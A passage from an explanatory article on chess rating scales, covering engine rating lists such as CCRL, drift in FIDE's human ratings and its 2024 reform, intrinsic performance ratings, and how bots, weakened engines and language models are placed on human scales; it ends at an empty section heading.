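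The objection is easy to check against CCRL (2026), the blitz list of 16 May. Each program in the table below scored between 49% and 51% against opponents whose average rating was close to its own. The last column gives the value of D that would produce each program's share of draws, ignoring White's advantage.

| Program | Rating | Share drawn | D required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viridithas 19.0.1 | 3742 | 86.8% | 460 |
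| Rice 8.0.0 | 3533 | 74.4% | 333 |
| Protej 0.6.8 | 3300 | 47.4% | 179 |
| SmarThink 1.98 | 3073 | 33.5% | 121 |
| Donna 4.1 | 2701 | 26.9% | 96 |
| AnMon 5.75 | 2505 | 22.0% | 78 |

A D of 194 fits programs rated about 3300, but it is far too low for the top programs and more than twice the right value for AnMon. The old default of 97.3 fits programs rated about 2700.

Kaufman thought 192 would be about right for ratings from 2700 or 2800 up to 4000, and 154 for a range starting at 2200. He preferred Ordo for anyone who wanted accurate ratings across the whole range, and expected CCRL's ratings to be too compressed at the top and too spread out at the bottom even after the refit. Another participant in the thread suggested making D rise linearly with the two opponents' average rating, which would add one more number to estimate. Judging by the table, this would be much better than a constant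 D but still not quite right, since D rises by about 18 points between ratings of 2505 and 2701 and by about 127 between 3533 and 3742.

### One program on several lists

CCRL also keeps lists for shuffled chess, and Stockfish's rating differs widely among them. The first three rows below come from Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (13th December)* (2025), and the last comes from the blitz list of May 2026. Chess960 is another name for Fischer Random. In double Chess960, White's and Black's back rows are shuffled separately.

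| List | Time for each side | Programs | Games | Stockfish 17.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess960 | 40 moves in 2 minutes | 557 | 799,676 | 4081 |
| Chess324 | 1 minute, plus 0.6 seconds a move | 69 | 126,407 | 3845 |
| Double Chess960 | 30 seconds, plus 0.3 seconds a move | 26 | 5,773 | 3797 |
| Blitz, ordinary chess (8 processors) | 2 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 2,782 | 1,961,809 | 3792 |

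The figure of about 3650 usually given for Stockfish belongs to the slower 40/15 list.

The 284-point difference between Stockfish's ratings in Chess960 and the double version comes mostly from the two lists' different zero points, not from how well it plays each game. Stash 37.0, a much weaker program, is rated 307 points higher on the first list than on the second, so Stockfish's lead over it is similar on both: 519 points in Chess960 and 542 in the double version. The same goes for Chess324. Where CCRL tested the same version of a program on both lists, its Chess960 rating is about 230 to 290 points higher than its Chess324 rating, with no clear trend from strong programs to weak ones.

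The blitz list differs from the Chess960 list in another way. These programs all ran on one processor:

| Program | Blitz | Chess960 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clover 9.1 | 3734 | 4026 | +292 |
| Sirius 9.0 | 3534 | 3735 | +201 |
| Stash 37.0 | 3427 | 3562 | +135 |
| Shredder 13 | 3283 | 3388 | +105 |
| Monty 1.0.0 | 3047 | 3119 | +72 |
| Tornado 8.0 | 2826 | 2804 | −22 |
| Pharaon 3.5.1 | 2566 | 2531 | −35 |

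The rating gap between Pharaon and Shredder is 20% larger in Chess960 than in ordinary chess, and the gap between Shredder and Clover is 41% larger. Because these percentages differ, adding a constant to one column would not make it match the other, even after multiplying every rating in it by the same factor. The most likely cause is the number of draws between strong programs in ordinary chess, though BayesElo also fits a separate D to each list.

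Restarting a list can also change the ratings. Banks restarted CCRL's Chess324 list from scratch in 2026, and by September Stockfish 18 was rated 3829, 16 points below version 17.1's rating on the old list. Four other programs appear in the same version on both lists (Obsidian 16, Clover 9.1, Integral 7 and Dragon 3.3), and their ratings fell by 17 points on average. Stockfish 18's average lead over those four was therefore almost exactly the same as version 17.1's had been.

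### Where the origin sits

Both groups have chosen to move their origins. In the thread *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction*, one forum member recalled that CEGT's ratings used to run about 50 points below CCRL's. CCRL then subtracted 100 points from its ratings and CEGT subtracted 200, which widened the gap to 150. The member would have preferred all the lists to give one well-known program the same fixed rating. Another wanted the groups to agree on a common starting point, because otherwise nobody could tell whose ratings were most accurate. Adam Hair replied, "How do you judge which is more accurate?" If two lists differ only in their origin, game results can't show that either is more accurate.

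A difference of that size remains. In February 2026, Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, rated Stockfish 18 at 3612, Quanticade 3.0 at 3570 and Tarnished 5.0 at 3566, on one processor with 10 minutes a side plus 5 seconds per move. CCRL's blitz list has both Quanticade and Tarnished at 3728, about 160 points higher. The close match with 150 may be partly luck, because CCRL has refitted its ratings in the meantime and the thinking times differ.

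A common anchor, such as SCCT's Shredder 13, would remove such differences at only one point on the scale. If CCRL gave Shredder the same rating in blitz and Chess960, Clover's two ratings would still be 187 points apart.

The participants in *CCRL scaling versus human player* (2019) thought CCRL's scale was, if anything, conservative, so a program it rated 2800 would do better than a person rated 2800 by FIDE. But the comparison depended on hardware, even for a single program. One participant would have backed Magnus Carlsen against the program Minic if it ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, but would have backed Minic if it ran on the hardware of a top computer championship.

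### Draws at the top

In the older CCRL figures collected by the Chessprogramming wiki, programs drew 31.0% of their games at 40 moves in 4 minutes and 37.2% at 40 moves in 40 minutes. By May 2026 the share of draws on the blitz list had reached 45.9%, an average that includes thousands of games between weak programs. Among the leading programs, the share was mostly above 75%.

The program Reckless 0.9.0 shows how frequent draws keep ratings close together. It played 1,590 blitz games, drew 89.9% of them and scored 54.8%, which works out to about 157 wins and about four losses. Yet its rating was only 28 points above the average of its opponents. Elo's formula would put it 33 points above, so BayesElo explains little of why the gap is small. The main reason is that the program drew so many games that its score stayed near 50%, even though it almost never lost.

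Improvements in the top engines therefore barely change their ratings. In March 2024, five versions of Stockfish from 14.1 to 16.1, released over more than two years, were within 22 points of one another on the blitz list, and the newest was fourth. The Chess960 list has been slightly more responsive. CCRL (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 in February, compared with 4081 for version 17.1 in December, but by September version 18 had fallen to 4093.

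One answer is to rate engines by wins and losses alone, which Kaufman explains in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* is called "WILO". For Reckless's blitz games, this would increase the lead from 28 points to between 600 and 700. That figure would depend on about four lost games, so one loss more or less would change it by some 40 to 50 points. It would also have a different meaning, since WILO predicts who will win a decisive game rather than how many points each side will score.

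### Unfair openings

Most testers who want to distinguish between the best programs start them from openings that favor one side. The programs play each opening twice, switching sides, so neither gets an overall advantage. The pair finishes 1–1 if the opening is too even, because both games are drawn, or if it is too one-sided, because the favored side wins both. The useful openings are near the border between a win and a draw, where a slightly better program may win with the favored side and draw with the other, scoring 1½–½.

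People choose such openings for the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running online contest. They aim for an advantage of about 1.00 on modern Stockfish's scale, at which the favored side should win half the time. An advantage of 0.80 would lead almost entirely to pairs of draws. The tester Stefan Pohl compiled a widely used collection of unbalanced openings called Unbalanced Human Openings (UHO).

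CCRL has kept its general openings. In the March 2024 discussion, Modern Times called it pointless to keep testing the top programs in the traditional way, and guessed that choosing a different balanced collection of openings could change a rating by up to 10 points. That is nearly half the range covered by the five Stockfish versions. Banks replied that testing any other way would "skew and invalidate all of our testing", and pointed out that Pohl had kept a separate list for the unbalanced openings.

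Banks had a point. By Kaufman's rule of thumb, doubling a gain measured from openings near the border gives a good estimate of the gain in WILO, a scale on which gaps between top programs are far wider than on an ordinary list. Adding games from such openings to CCRL's pool would widen the gaps between the programs that played them and leave the other gaps unchanged. BayesElo would also model these games poorly, because it assumes that White has the same advantage in every game, while White's advantage in a UHO opening is very different from that in a balanced one. As a participant in Modern Times's thread noted, it also does not properly treat two games from the same lopsided opening as a pair.

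### Stockfish's own tests

Stockfish's developers need to know whether a proposed change makes their program stronger, not where it stands on any list. Since 2013 volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a system that plays the changed program against the current one in pairs of games from unbalanced openings. Fishtest compares two hypotheses as results come in, for example that the change gains nothing or that it gains a small fixed amount, and stops once the results clearly favor one. A typical test takes tens of thousands of games.

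Fishtest states those amounts in "normalized Elo", a measure by the mathematician Michel Van den Bergh. It divides the lead by the amount of chance in the results:

normalized Elo = 347 × (score − 0.5) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the result of a single game. Between equal players who never draw, σ is 0.5, and for small leads the formula then agrees with ordinary Elo.

If a new version scores 51%, its lead is 7 points in ordinary Elo, however many games are drawn. The lead in normalized Elo is also 7 with no draws, but when 80% of games are drawn, σ falls to 0.22 and the normalized lead rises to nearly 16. The lead is then easier to tell from luck, because it reaches two standard errors after only about 2,000 games, compared with about 10,000 without draws. Normalized Elo therefore measures how quickly a test can detect an improvement.

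For unbalanced openings, Fishtest calculates σ from the total score of each pair of games, which can be 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2. If White wins both games of a pair, each program gets one point and the pair provides no evidence about which is stronger. Counting the two games as independent would treat the effect of the opening as luck and make σ too large.

Normalized Elo works well for choosing between two versions of a program, but less well as a scale across a wide range of strength. It varies with the openings and the thinking time, and there is no simple rule for adding up gaps across a chain of programs. Because Fishtest plays Stockfish against itself, its results may also show the spreading effect that Karlsson suspected on the Swedish list.

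### How far up the scale can go

Regan's argument for a ceiling, mentioned earlier for a program that draws half its games, works for any share. If a program can draw a share s of its games against any opponent, the greatest lead that an opponent's results against it can justify is

400 × log10((1 − s/2) / (s/2)) points.

| Share drawn against any opponent | Greatest possible lead |
|---|---|
| 20% | 382 |
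| 50% | 191 |
| 90% | 35 |

Regan adds that the program might have to choose slightly inferior moves at random. If it always played the same moves, an opponent who knew its weaknesses in advance could steer every game towards them.

When Regan wrote, in about 2017, no program on TCEC's list was rated above 3230, and he thought the ceiling in chess might be near. We can partly test this by using the formula in reverse. Houdini 6, a leading program of that year, is 272 points below Stockfish 17.1 on CCRL's blitz list of May 2026 (on four processors instead of eight). That gap implies a score of 17%, so Houdini would draw at most 35% of its games against Stockfish, and presumably no more against a perfect player. The ceiling was therefore at least 270 points above the best programs of 2017.

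Reckless's record suggests that there is much less room now, but its opponents were other programs with similar strengths and perhaps similar blind spots. It drew 90% of its games against them but might not be able to do that against perfect play. If it could, nothing could ever be rated more than 35 points above it on a list based on balanced openings.

Unbalanced openings would raise the ceiling on a perfect player's lead over a program. A perfect player would win every theoretically won position and at least draw every theoretically drawn one, whichever side it had. A program playing against it would lose half a point each time it failed to win a won position or hold a drawn one. Openings near the border between won and drawn make both mistakes more likely, so the program would score less than it would from balanced openings.

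## Human chess ratings: how they drift and how the drift is checked

In August 2000, SSDF took 100 points off its list to try to match the ratings of human players. The cut made sense only if a human rating of 2400 stood for about the same skill in 2000 as in the late 1980s, when games against Swedish players had set the level of the list. But human ratings can drift, because FIDE calculates them from games between people, who learn, age and retire. Ratings inflate when the same number comes to stand for less skill, and deflate when it comes to stand for more.

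Chess players also often use "inflation" to mean that the same rating now corresponds to a lower place in the world. Regan, Macieja and Haworth point out in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that ratings show this standing as well as skill. In 1981 Anatoly Karpov led the list with 2695, and about thirty years later 45 players were at 2700 or above. A 2700 rating no longer made a player a contender for the world title, but the level of skill it represented had fallen only if those 45 played worse than Karpov had.

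### How points enter and leave the pool

Two players with the same K only exchange points, so a player who improves has to take points from someone else. *Are antichess ratings deflating?*, by plentifulnoodles, gives an extreme example with two players, rated 1200 and 2400. The weaker one improves until they are equally strong. With K at 20, their first draw moves almost 10 points from the higher rating to the lower, and after enough games both ratings reach 1800.

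| | Strength before | Strength after | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving player | 1200 | 2400 | 1200 | 1800 |
| Steady player | 2400 | 2400 | 2400 | 1800 |
| Average | 1800 | 2400 | 1800 | 1800 |

The steady player has lost 600 points while playing as well as ever. The error spreads when either of them plays outsiders. A visitor correctly rated 2400 will score 50% against them, although the formula predicts 97%, and will lose about 9 points for a single draw. The visitor is then slightly underrated and takes points from the next opponent.

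Retirement can also lower ratings. Someone who enters at 1400 and retires at 2000 takes 600 points out of the pool, and a successor who also enters at 1400 has to win 600 points from the remaining players to reach the same rating. Players who decline before they retire lose points to others, which pushes ratings up.

The effect of newcomers on drift depends on whether their first ratings are accurate. A weak newcomer with a correct rating causes no drift, because the average rating and the average skill fall together. An underrated newcomer takes points from opponents even without improving. Jeff Sonas, who had studied the computer ratings and later advised FIDE on its own ratings, measured this effect in *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024). From 2010 to 2013, players whose first rating was in the 1100s gained an average of 22 points in their next 15 games, while those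 who started above 2000 lost points. Low first ratings were too low and high ones too high, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. Sonas compares what happened after 2015 to a "deflation engine", because first ratings between 1000 and 1199 became the most common and far more newcomers were gaining points than losing them.

A federation can add points back to the pool by using different values of K for different players. FIDE sets K at 40 for juniors rated below 2300 and at 20 for most adults. If a junior rated 1500 draws with an adult rated 1700, the junior gains 10.4 points and the adult loses 5.2, so the pool gains 5.2. If the junior loses, the pool shrinks by 4.8. The pool therefore grows when juniors do better against adults than their ratings predict. But two juniors who play each other only swap points, however fast both are improving.

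Since 1976, Chess Scotland has used a remedy that adds points to a junior's rating, depending on age, before calculating an opponent's expected score. An earlier report also titled *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2023) quotes a description of this method from a respondent to FIDE's consultation. Suppose the addition is 100 points and two juniors rated 1000 draw. Each was expected to score only 36% against an opponent counted as 1100, so both gain rating points.

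Rating floors also affect drift. FIDE's first list, in 1971, had about 600 players and a floor of 2200. FIDE later lowered the floor in steps to 1000, which let in many weak players who were about to improve. The American federation gave members personal floors in response to deflation caused by its juniors. A player at their personal floor loses no points in a defeat, but the winner still gains some, so each such defeat adds points to the system.

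### A stretched scale

Deflation that starts among weak players lowers the bottom of the scale first, so it changes the size of a rating point as well as the overall level of ratings. Sonas found that players with a 200-point advantage had scored 68% over the previous five years, whereas FIDE's table predicts 76%. Against opponents rated 1400, players rated about 1000 performed at 1144 and players rated about 2000 performed at 1731. A gap of 1,000 rating points therefore corresponded to less than 600 points in actual results.

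Age might explain this, since juniors are often better than their ratings and older players worse. After the grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja commented on the proposal, Sonas repeated the analysis with only players aged 20 to 38, whose scores come closest to predictions, and the ratings still overstated the gaps. Players in the 1200s and 1300s, for example, were rated a little under 200 points below those in the 1400s and 1500s on average and should have scored 25% or 26% against them. They scored 34%, as if the gap were 117 points. In all four pairs of neighboring groups, the rating gaps had to shrink by 39% or 40% to fit the results.

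Another possible explanation is luck. When one player is rated 200 points above another, luck usually accounts for part of the gap, so the real difference is smaller on average. Regan says that favorites with a 200-point lead score under 75% because ratings are uncertain. To explain all of Sonas's result, however, the rating errors would have to be very large, with a standard deviation of about 200 points in a pool where the standard deviation of true strength is 250. Luck probably explains part of the stretching, and a growing number of newcomers with few games would add to it.

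Sonas's evidence that deflation had reached the top comes from counting players. Every January since 2010, FIDE's list, including inactive players, had contained between 20,000 and 21,000 people rated 2200 or above, while the number rated below 1800 grew enormously. The number rated 2200 or above had fallen every year since 2018. The number rated 2600 or above fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023.

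Regan, Macieja and Haworth offered a different explanation for the plateau before most of it had happened. They fitted a standard curve for population growth with limited resources to the number of players rated at least 2203. The curve levelled off at about 22,250 players, and there were already nearly 21,000, so they expected little further growth. Such a curve can explain why the group stopped growing, but it never falls, so it can't explain why the group then shrank.

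### The reform of March 2024

FIDE accepted most of Sonas's proposals. On 1 March 2024 it changed every standard rating R below 2000 to

R + 0.4 × (2000 − R).

FIDE raised ratings of 1000 to 1400 and ratings of 1500 to 1700. The order of the players stayed the same, but a 100-point gap below 2000 shrank to 60. According to *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, the change affected about 350,000 people, or 85% of the list. Sonas had estimated that it would add about 70 million points, an average of 200 per affected player.

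FIDE changed three other rules at the same time:

- The floor rose from 1000 to 1400.
- A newcomer's first rating now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.
- A rating difference above 400 counts as 400 in every game, which caps the favorite's expected score at 92%. Since 2022 a player had been able to benefit from this rule only once per tournament.

The imaginary draws pull first ratings toward the middle. Suppose a newcomer scores one point in five games against opponents rated 1500. Without the imaginary draws, Elo's formula gives 1259. With them, the newcomer has two points from seven games against opponents averaging 1586, and the formula gives 1427.

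FIDE did not change ratings of 2000 and above. These were also too spread out, though less so, but Sonas wanted to avoid interfering with professionals' ratings and titles. Sonas estimated that deflation had removed the equivalent of 110 million points, so the 70 million would restore about 64% of the loss. When Sonas recalculated the games of 2022 and 2023 as if the compression had already happened, the gap between predicted and actual scores shrank by about two thirds.

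*FIDE Ratings Revisited* found that on the lists from March 2024 to June 2025, the average rating was still falling by about one point a month and the rating needed to be in the top 1% was falling too. It concludes that deflation has continued, but neither trend is good evidence for this, because adding weak players would lower both figures even if every rating were exactly right. The list was gaining about 3,500 players a month. On a list of some 420,000, that many newcomers entering 120 points below the average would lower it by one point. A better test would be to repeat Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual scores.

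Under the new floor, players who fell below 1400 became unrated. FIDE's *Recent changes in rating calculations* explains that the system then failed to put them back on the list properly when they qualified again. FIDE had to reprocess past results, which slightly changed some of their opponents' ratings.

In October 2025 FIDE dropped the 400-point rule for players rated 2650 and above, to stop them from collecting rating points against amateurs. *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* (Friedel, 2025) quotes Sonas's finding that players rated 2600 to 2799 had scored 96.5% in 199 games against people below 2000. A typical score over 13 such games would be 12½, which gained a grandmaster 5 rating points under the old rule. If the opponents are rated 750 points lower, the expected score in FIDE's table is now 13 out of 13, so the grandmaster loses 5 rating points. The opponents usually lose rating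 points too, because the 400-point rule still applies to them and gives them an expected score of about one point between them, while they will usually score half a point. Both sides lose on average because their expected scores add up to about 14 points when only 13 are available. These games are too rare to affect the whole pool much, but they show how a rule meant to prevent abuse can cause deflation.

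FIDE has also changed which games count toward standard ratings. FIDE (2025) describes a trial that includes top players' games at 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. This gives each player 75 minutes for 60 moves, compared with the usual minimum of 120. ChessBase reports that Magnus Carlsen lost almost 20 rating points in the "Fast Classic" part of one event in 2026. If faster games become common, a standard rating will measure a somewhat different skill.

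### Judging the moves

Game results alone can't show whether a player rated 2600 today is as strong as one rated 2600 in 1978, because the two never meet, but their moves can be compared. Moves also provide many more data points than results. Regan (2012) estimates that a professional may play only 50 games in a year but make 1,500 important decisions in them.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, had the program Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 possible moves in each position, searching to a reported depth of 13 ply. They left out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. A move's error is the difference between its value and that of the best move. Because people make bigger errors when one side has an advantage, Regan and Haworth scaled errors down in such positions.

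They then looked for an imaginary player whose choices would match the real player's. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with scaled error δ has probability

p₀ raised to the power e^((δ/s)^c),

and all the probabilities must add up to one. The number s describes how well the player notices small differences between moves, and c how consistently the player avoids bad ones. Suppose there are only two possible moves and the worse one has a scaled error of 0.2 pawns. With the values fitted to players rated 2700, the imaginary player finds the better move 75% of the time, compared with 68% for players rated 1600. If the error is a full pawn, the figures are 93% and 82%.

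Finally, the imaginary player's expected average error, E, on a fixed set of positions gives the Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR. In the version by Regan, Macieja and Haworth,

IPR = 3571 − 15,413 × E.

Every player is assessed on the same positions because some players' own games are easier than others'. An expected error of 0.0624 pawns on those positions gives an Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR) of about 2610.

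The two constants come from games played between 2006 and 2009 by players with known FIDE ratings, so the zero point and unit of the IPR scale come from human ratings of those years. Rybka applies the same standard to games from other years.

### Inflation across the decades

Regan, Macieja and Haworth calculated IPRs for players close to each round-numbered rating in three periods:

| FIDE rating | 1976–79 | 1991–94 | 2006–09 |
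|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | – | 2630 | 2690 |
| 2600 | 2647 | 2639 | 2611 |
| 2500 | 2559 | 2482 | 2510 |
| 2400 | 2397 | 2396 | 2422 |
| 2300 | 2277 | 2237 | 2293 |
| 2200 | – | 2169 | 2213 |

If ratings had inflated, players with the same FIDE rating would have had higher IPRs in the earlier periods. Across the four rating levels with data for all three periods, the average IPRs are 2470, 2439 and 2459. The net change over thirty years is 11 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The top players of about 2010 seem to have deserved their higher ratings.

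This doesn't contradict Sonas, whose evidence of deflation comes mostly from later years and lower ratings. The table also shows slight signs of stretching. The 300 rating points between 2300 and 2600 corresponded to 370 IPR points in the first period, 402 in the second and 318 in the third. With so few groups, that could be chance.

The same approach can compare groups of players who rarely play each other. Regan and colleagues analyzed 220 games from the 2011 Canadian Open and tentatively concluded that Canadians' FIDE ratings were too low for their skill, probably because they had few chances to play in FIDE-rated events.

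However, move quality can change for reasons other than skill. plentifulnoodles used a simpler measure, the average loss per move, to study antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. On the website Lichess, players rated 2000 and 2200 made smaller errors over the years, a sign of rating deflation. In 2020 their errors grew again, at least partly because hourly tournaments with very little thinking time had become popular.

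### Noise and a weak judge

IPRs for single events are very uncertain. At the Linares tournament in 1993, Karpov's IPR was 2569 and Garry Kasparov's was 2813. A year later, Karpov's was 2917 and Kasparov's was 2481. For the 1997 match, Regan gives Deep Blue 2850 and Kasparov 2585, with 95% margins of 190 and 260 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 265 points has a standard error of about 160. Estimating the difference from the six game results alone gives a standard error no larger than that, so analyzing the moves did not make the estimate more precise for this match.

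An IPR also depends on which engine evaluates the moves and how the moves are weighted. University at Buffalo's *General Methodological Issues Seen Via Intrinsic Performance Ratings* applies four engines and two ways of weighting moves to the 2024 Candidates tournaments. The eight resulting IPRs for the open section range from 2660 to 2745. The open players' FIDE ratings averaged 228 points above the women's, but their average IPR was only 76 points higher (2699 against 2623). The women may have been underrated. But IPR mainly measures accuracy and gives little credit for setting an opponent difficult problems, so each section's IPR may also depend on how difficult its players made the games for one another.

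IPR uses a program as the anchor for rating people, whereas the Swedish list used people as the anchor for rating programs. Regan and Haworth wanted a program so much stronger than the best players that its evaluations would be nearly perfect, but analyzing one game to depth 13 already took a processor core 6 to 8 hours. They estimated Rybka's playing strength at that depth to be only 2650 to 2700, below that of the best players whose games it was evaluating.

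An engine of that strength can still rank weaker players, because most of their disagreements with it are their mistakes, but as players get stronger, more of the disagreements are the engine's mistakes. A player who always agreed with Rybka would have an expected error of zero and an IPR of 3571, about 900 points above Rybka's strength at that depth. A perfect player would score lower, because Rybka would wrongly count some of its moves as errors. If this happened in one position in twenty, with an error of 0.3 pawns each time, the average error would be 0.015 pawns and the IPR about 3340.

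Regan warns that IPR "is really measuring similarity to RYBKA 3" and probably stops distinguishing between players somewhere below 3100. For the 2011, 2013 and 2015 world computer championships, Regan compared one leading program with the next four. Those groups of four had IPRs of 3035, 3095 and 3035. We can't tell from these figures alone whether the programs had stopped improving or had become too strong for IPR to measure.

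A stronger engine would raise this limit, but its results could not be compared with earlier ones unless someone reanalyzed all the old games. plentifulnoodles left out antichess games after May 2021 because Lichess had changed its engine at about that time.

### Endgames with exact answers

Chess does have a perfect judge for positions with few pieces. An endgame table lists every possible position with a given set of pieces and gives its result with best play. By 2017 the Lomonosov tables, computed in Moscow, covered all positions with up to seven pieces, counting both kings, and took up 140 terabytes. The longest forced win in them takes 545 moves. (A real game could end as a draw long before that, since either player can claim one after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so some uses need tables that take this rule into account.)

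These tables showed that some of what experts believed was wrong. Players used to think that a rook defending against a queen had to stay close to its king. Ken Thompson's tables showed that it could often move away safely and hold out for up to 31 moves. In 1978 Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win this ending against the program Belle. Browne failed on his first attempt. He then studied the ending and, on his second attempt, captured the rook on the fiftieth move, the last one permitted.

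Haworth therefore proposed using tables to rate people by how they play such endings in real games. No player, however strong, could find a mistake in the tables. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and many games finish with more than seven still on the board, so the tables cover little of what a chess rating measures. They also can't distinguish between programs that have access to them, since every such program can play these positions perfectly.

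## Joining separate pools: bots, weakened engines, odds games and contests

Endgame tables cover too little of the game to put people and programs on one scale, and a program at full strength beats people too often for us to learn much from the results. Some people have therefore had programs play on public websites. Others have weakened programs to human level or started them with a piece missing.

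### Bots with two ratings

The website Lichess lets programs play as bots and gives them ratings. The Computer Chess Index (CCI), a rating list based on controlled matches between engines, has tracked 13 such bots, so each has a rating in both pools. From these pairs Computer Chess Index (2026) derives an approximate conversion:

Lichess rating = CCI rating / 1.8225 + 987.

The slope means that a gap of 182 CCI points among engines corresponds to 100 points on Lichess. That is 0.55 Lichess points per CCI point, near the bottom of Tomic's range of 0.5 to 0.75 for the Swedish list. Elo's formula predicts a score of 74% for a 182-point gap and 64% for a 100-point gap. Both can be right, because bots on Lichess face more varied opponents, and the spreading effect that Karlsson suspected on the Swedish list would produce such a difference. However, bots on Lichess also play one another, so their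 ratings only partly reflect results against people.

The project has not yet used the formula to calibrate its list. It describes the two scales as not directly comparable and says that several signs call for caution. Its blitz ratings include some of them:

| Bot | CCI | Lichess, by the formula | Lichess, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mover | 0 | 987 | 446 |
| Stockfish 18, weakest of three bots | 1427 | 1770 | 1685 |
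| Zeppelin 1.4.0 | 2217 | 2203 | 1961 |
| Sykora 0.2.1 | 2484 | 2350 | 2521 |
| Anodos 1.3.0 | 2547 | 2385 | 2311 |
| Stockfish 18, strongest of three bots | 3582 | 2952 | 2981 |

The formula overrates the random mover by 541 points. For the other 12 bots, its average error is about 90 points across blitz and the faster bullet games. Anodos is 63 points ahead of Sykora on the CCI list and 210 behind on Lichess, which no straight line can reproduce.

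*A direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, by nimh, JJJ and Laskos, discusses a similar rule for CCRL's ratings. Kai Laskos's rule of thumb is that a CCRL point is worth 0.70 FIDE points and that the two scales cross at 2800. By that rule, Stockfish's CCRL rating of 3650 converts to a FIDE rating of 3395. But Laskos suspected that the factor for the top engines was only 0.4 to 0.5, which would give 3140 to 3225. CCRL has since refitted its ratings, so the crossing point may have moved.

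### Engines set to a human rating

Many engines can play below their full strength, at a rating the user chooses, such as 1500. Stockfish does this by sometimes picking an inferior move on purpose, more often at lower settings. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) points out that even the weakest setting can look far ahead and then play the wrong move.

In a July 2019 note, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, the developer Joost VandeVondele explained how Stockfish first calibrated this option. Stockfish played at 17 settings in a tournament with two other programs, goldfish and sungorus. VandeVondele fixed goldfish's rating at 2000, roughly its CCRL rating, and calculated the other ratings from the games. At 15 of the 17 settings, the calculated rating matched the setting within its margin of error, which ranged from about 25 to 52 points. The other two fell outside their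 margins by 4 and 6 points.

This shows that the settings are broadly consistent with one another. The link to CCRL was poorer, and VandeVondele called it "a bit weak". Sungorus finished 205 points above goldfish in the tournament, but their CCRL ratings were 300 points apart. If that ratio held along the whole scale, Stockfish's top setting of 2837 would have corresponded to about 3160 on CCRL. Stockfish's developers have since recalibrated the option with longer games. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, it now runs from 1320 to 3190 and is still anchored to CCRL rather than to games against people.

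Larry Kaufman had the same difficulty with the program Komodo Dragon. In *Komodo Dragon 2.6 Released*, Kaufman reported that the program matched an old version of Rybka almost perfectly when set to Rybka's CCRL rating, but called it "debatable" whether the settings were right in human terms. For *Is Komodo UCI_ELO Settings too Weak or too Strong?*, Kaufman tested settings 100 points apart, from 600 to 2800, in 500-game matches against engines from CCRL's list. The engines' ratings came out about 30% closer together than on CCRL, in line with Laskos's factor of 0.70. Kaufman concluded that the settings from 900 to 1600 were probably too hard for people with those ratings, and that those around 1900 might be too easy. In Coombs, Picado and Kaufman's *Will Komodo Dragon3 have a level based on ratings?*, Kaufman estimates that a setting plays about 60 points stronger on four processor threads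 than on one.

Each Maia network is trained to predict the moves of people at a particular rating. The version trained on players rated 1100 has a blitz rating of about 1546 on Lichess, according to Ferdy (2021), a member of a computer chess forum. A likely reason for the higher rating is that the network picks the most common human move, and people's worst blunders are too varied for any one of them to be the most common.

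Ferdy converted 1546 to a FIDE rating of 1410 and had this Maia play 100 games against each of several engines set to 1500. By their labels, the engines should have scored 63%. Rybka scored 99% and Minic 98.5%, which put them at 2217 and 2145. Maia doesn't search ahead, so it may do worse against engines than a person of its rating would. Even so, the two engines' ratings based on Maia's results were about 700 points above their labels.

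### Language models on borrowed scales

Researchers who test language models at chess often use these engines as anchors. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) first had models play an opponent that moved at random, and many of the models failed to complete their games. The best models then played Komodo's Dragon 1, 30 games at each skill level they faced. The researchers took level 1 as 250 on Chess.com, added 125 for each further level, and estimated each model's rating as the one that best predicted its results. OpenAI's o3, at its low reasoning setting, received a rating of 758.

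Their margin of error covers luck in the games but treats the engine's ratings as exact. If each level added 100 points rather than 125, level 5 would be at 650 instead of 750, and level 24 at 2550 instead of 3125. The error would grow as testers moved to higher levels to keep up with better models.

ChessBenchLLM, another test, links its ratings to human ones in more steps. It fixes the ratings of several Maia networks, an engine called Eubos and a random mover, and uses them to place language models on Lichess's scale for slow games. It then converts those ratings to FIDE's using a survey that covers only ratings between 1715 and 2500. The random mover is set at 400 because that is Lichess's minimum, while CCI's random mover has 446 in blitz and 662 in bullet. ChessBenchLLM predicts that language models will do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at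 finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

Other researchers rely on Stockfish's strength settings. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) fits a straight line relating the ratings from its own games to Stockfish's published ratings, which adjusts the size of a rating point as well as the zero point. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates one of its models at 2630 from games against Stockfish and describes it as stronger than about 90% of human grandmasters.

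Errors accumulate along such a chain in different ways. If each of four links has an independent standard error of 40 points, the total standard error is 40 × √4 = 80 points. If every link is 40 points too high, the total is 160 points too high. Errors in the size of the unit multiply. If a point loses 10% of its value at each of the four links, a lead of 1,000 points at the far end is worth only 0.9⁴ × 1,000 ≈ 656 points at the near end.

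A program rated 2630 on Stockfish's 2019 scale would have a FIDE rating of 2681 under Laskos's rule, if 2630 is a correct CCRL rating. If CCRL was also right about the gap between goldfish and sungorus, the program's CCRL rating is instead about 2920 and its FIDE rating about 2885. The FIDE estimates therefore range from the level of a strong grandmaster to about 80 points above Magnus Carlsen's current rating. The 28-point margin on sungorus's rating alone moves the higher estimate by 80 to 100 points.

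### Removing a piece

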